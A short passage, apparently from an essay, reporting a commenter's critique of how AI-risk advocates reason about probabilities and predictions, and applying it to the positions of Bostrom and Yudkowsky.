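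The best reply came from a commenter who thinks AI risk deserves serious attention but agreed with part of the criticism. The commenter argued that people who warn about AI often treat an informal argument as if it were as reliable as the mathematics in it. The expected value formula is sound, but it doesn't determine which probability to use. People also claim a good record of predictions without having written them all down, so they may remember the successes and forget the failures. The satirist, now writing seriously, added that stock pickers also misjudge their own results, even though they could measure them exactly.

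This criticism applies to both sides of the present dispute. Bostrom's delays depend on how much of the risk from superintelligence a year of research removes, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that a kind of machine nobody has built would cause disaster. Bostrom at least warns readers at the top of the online version not to fixate on his numbers.
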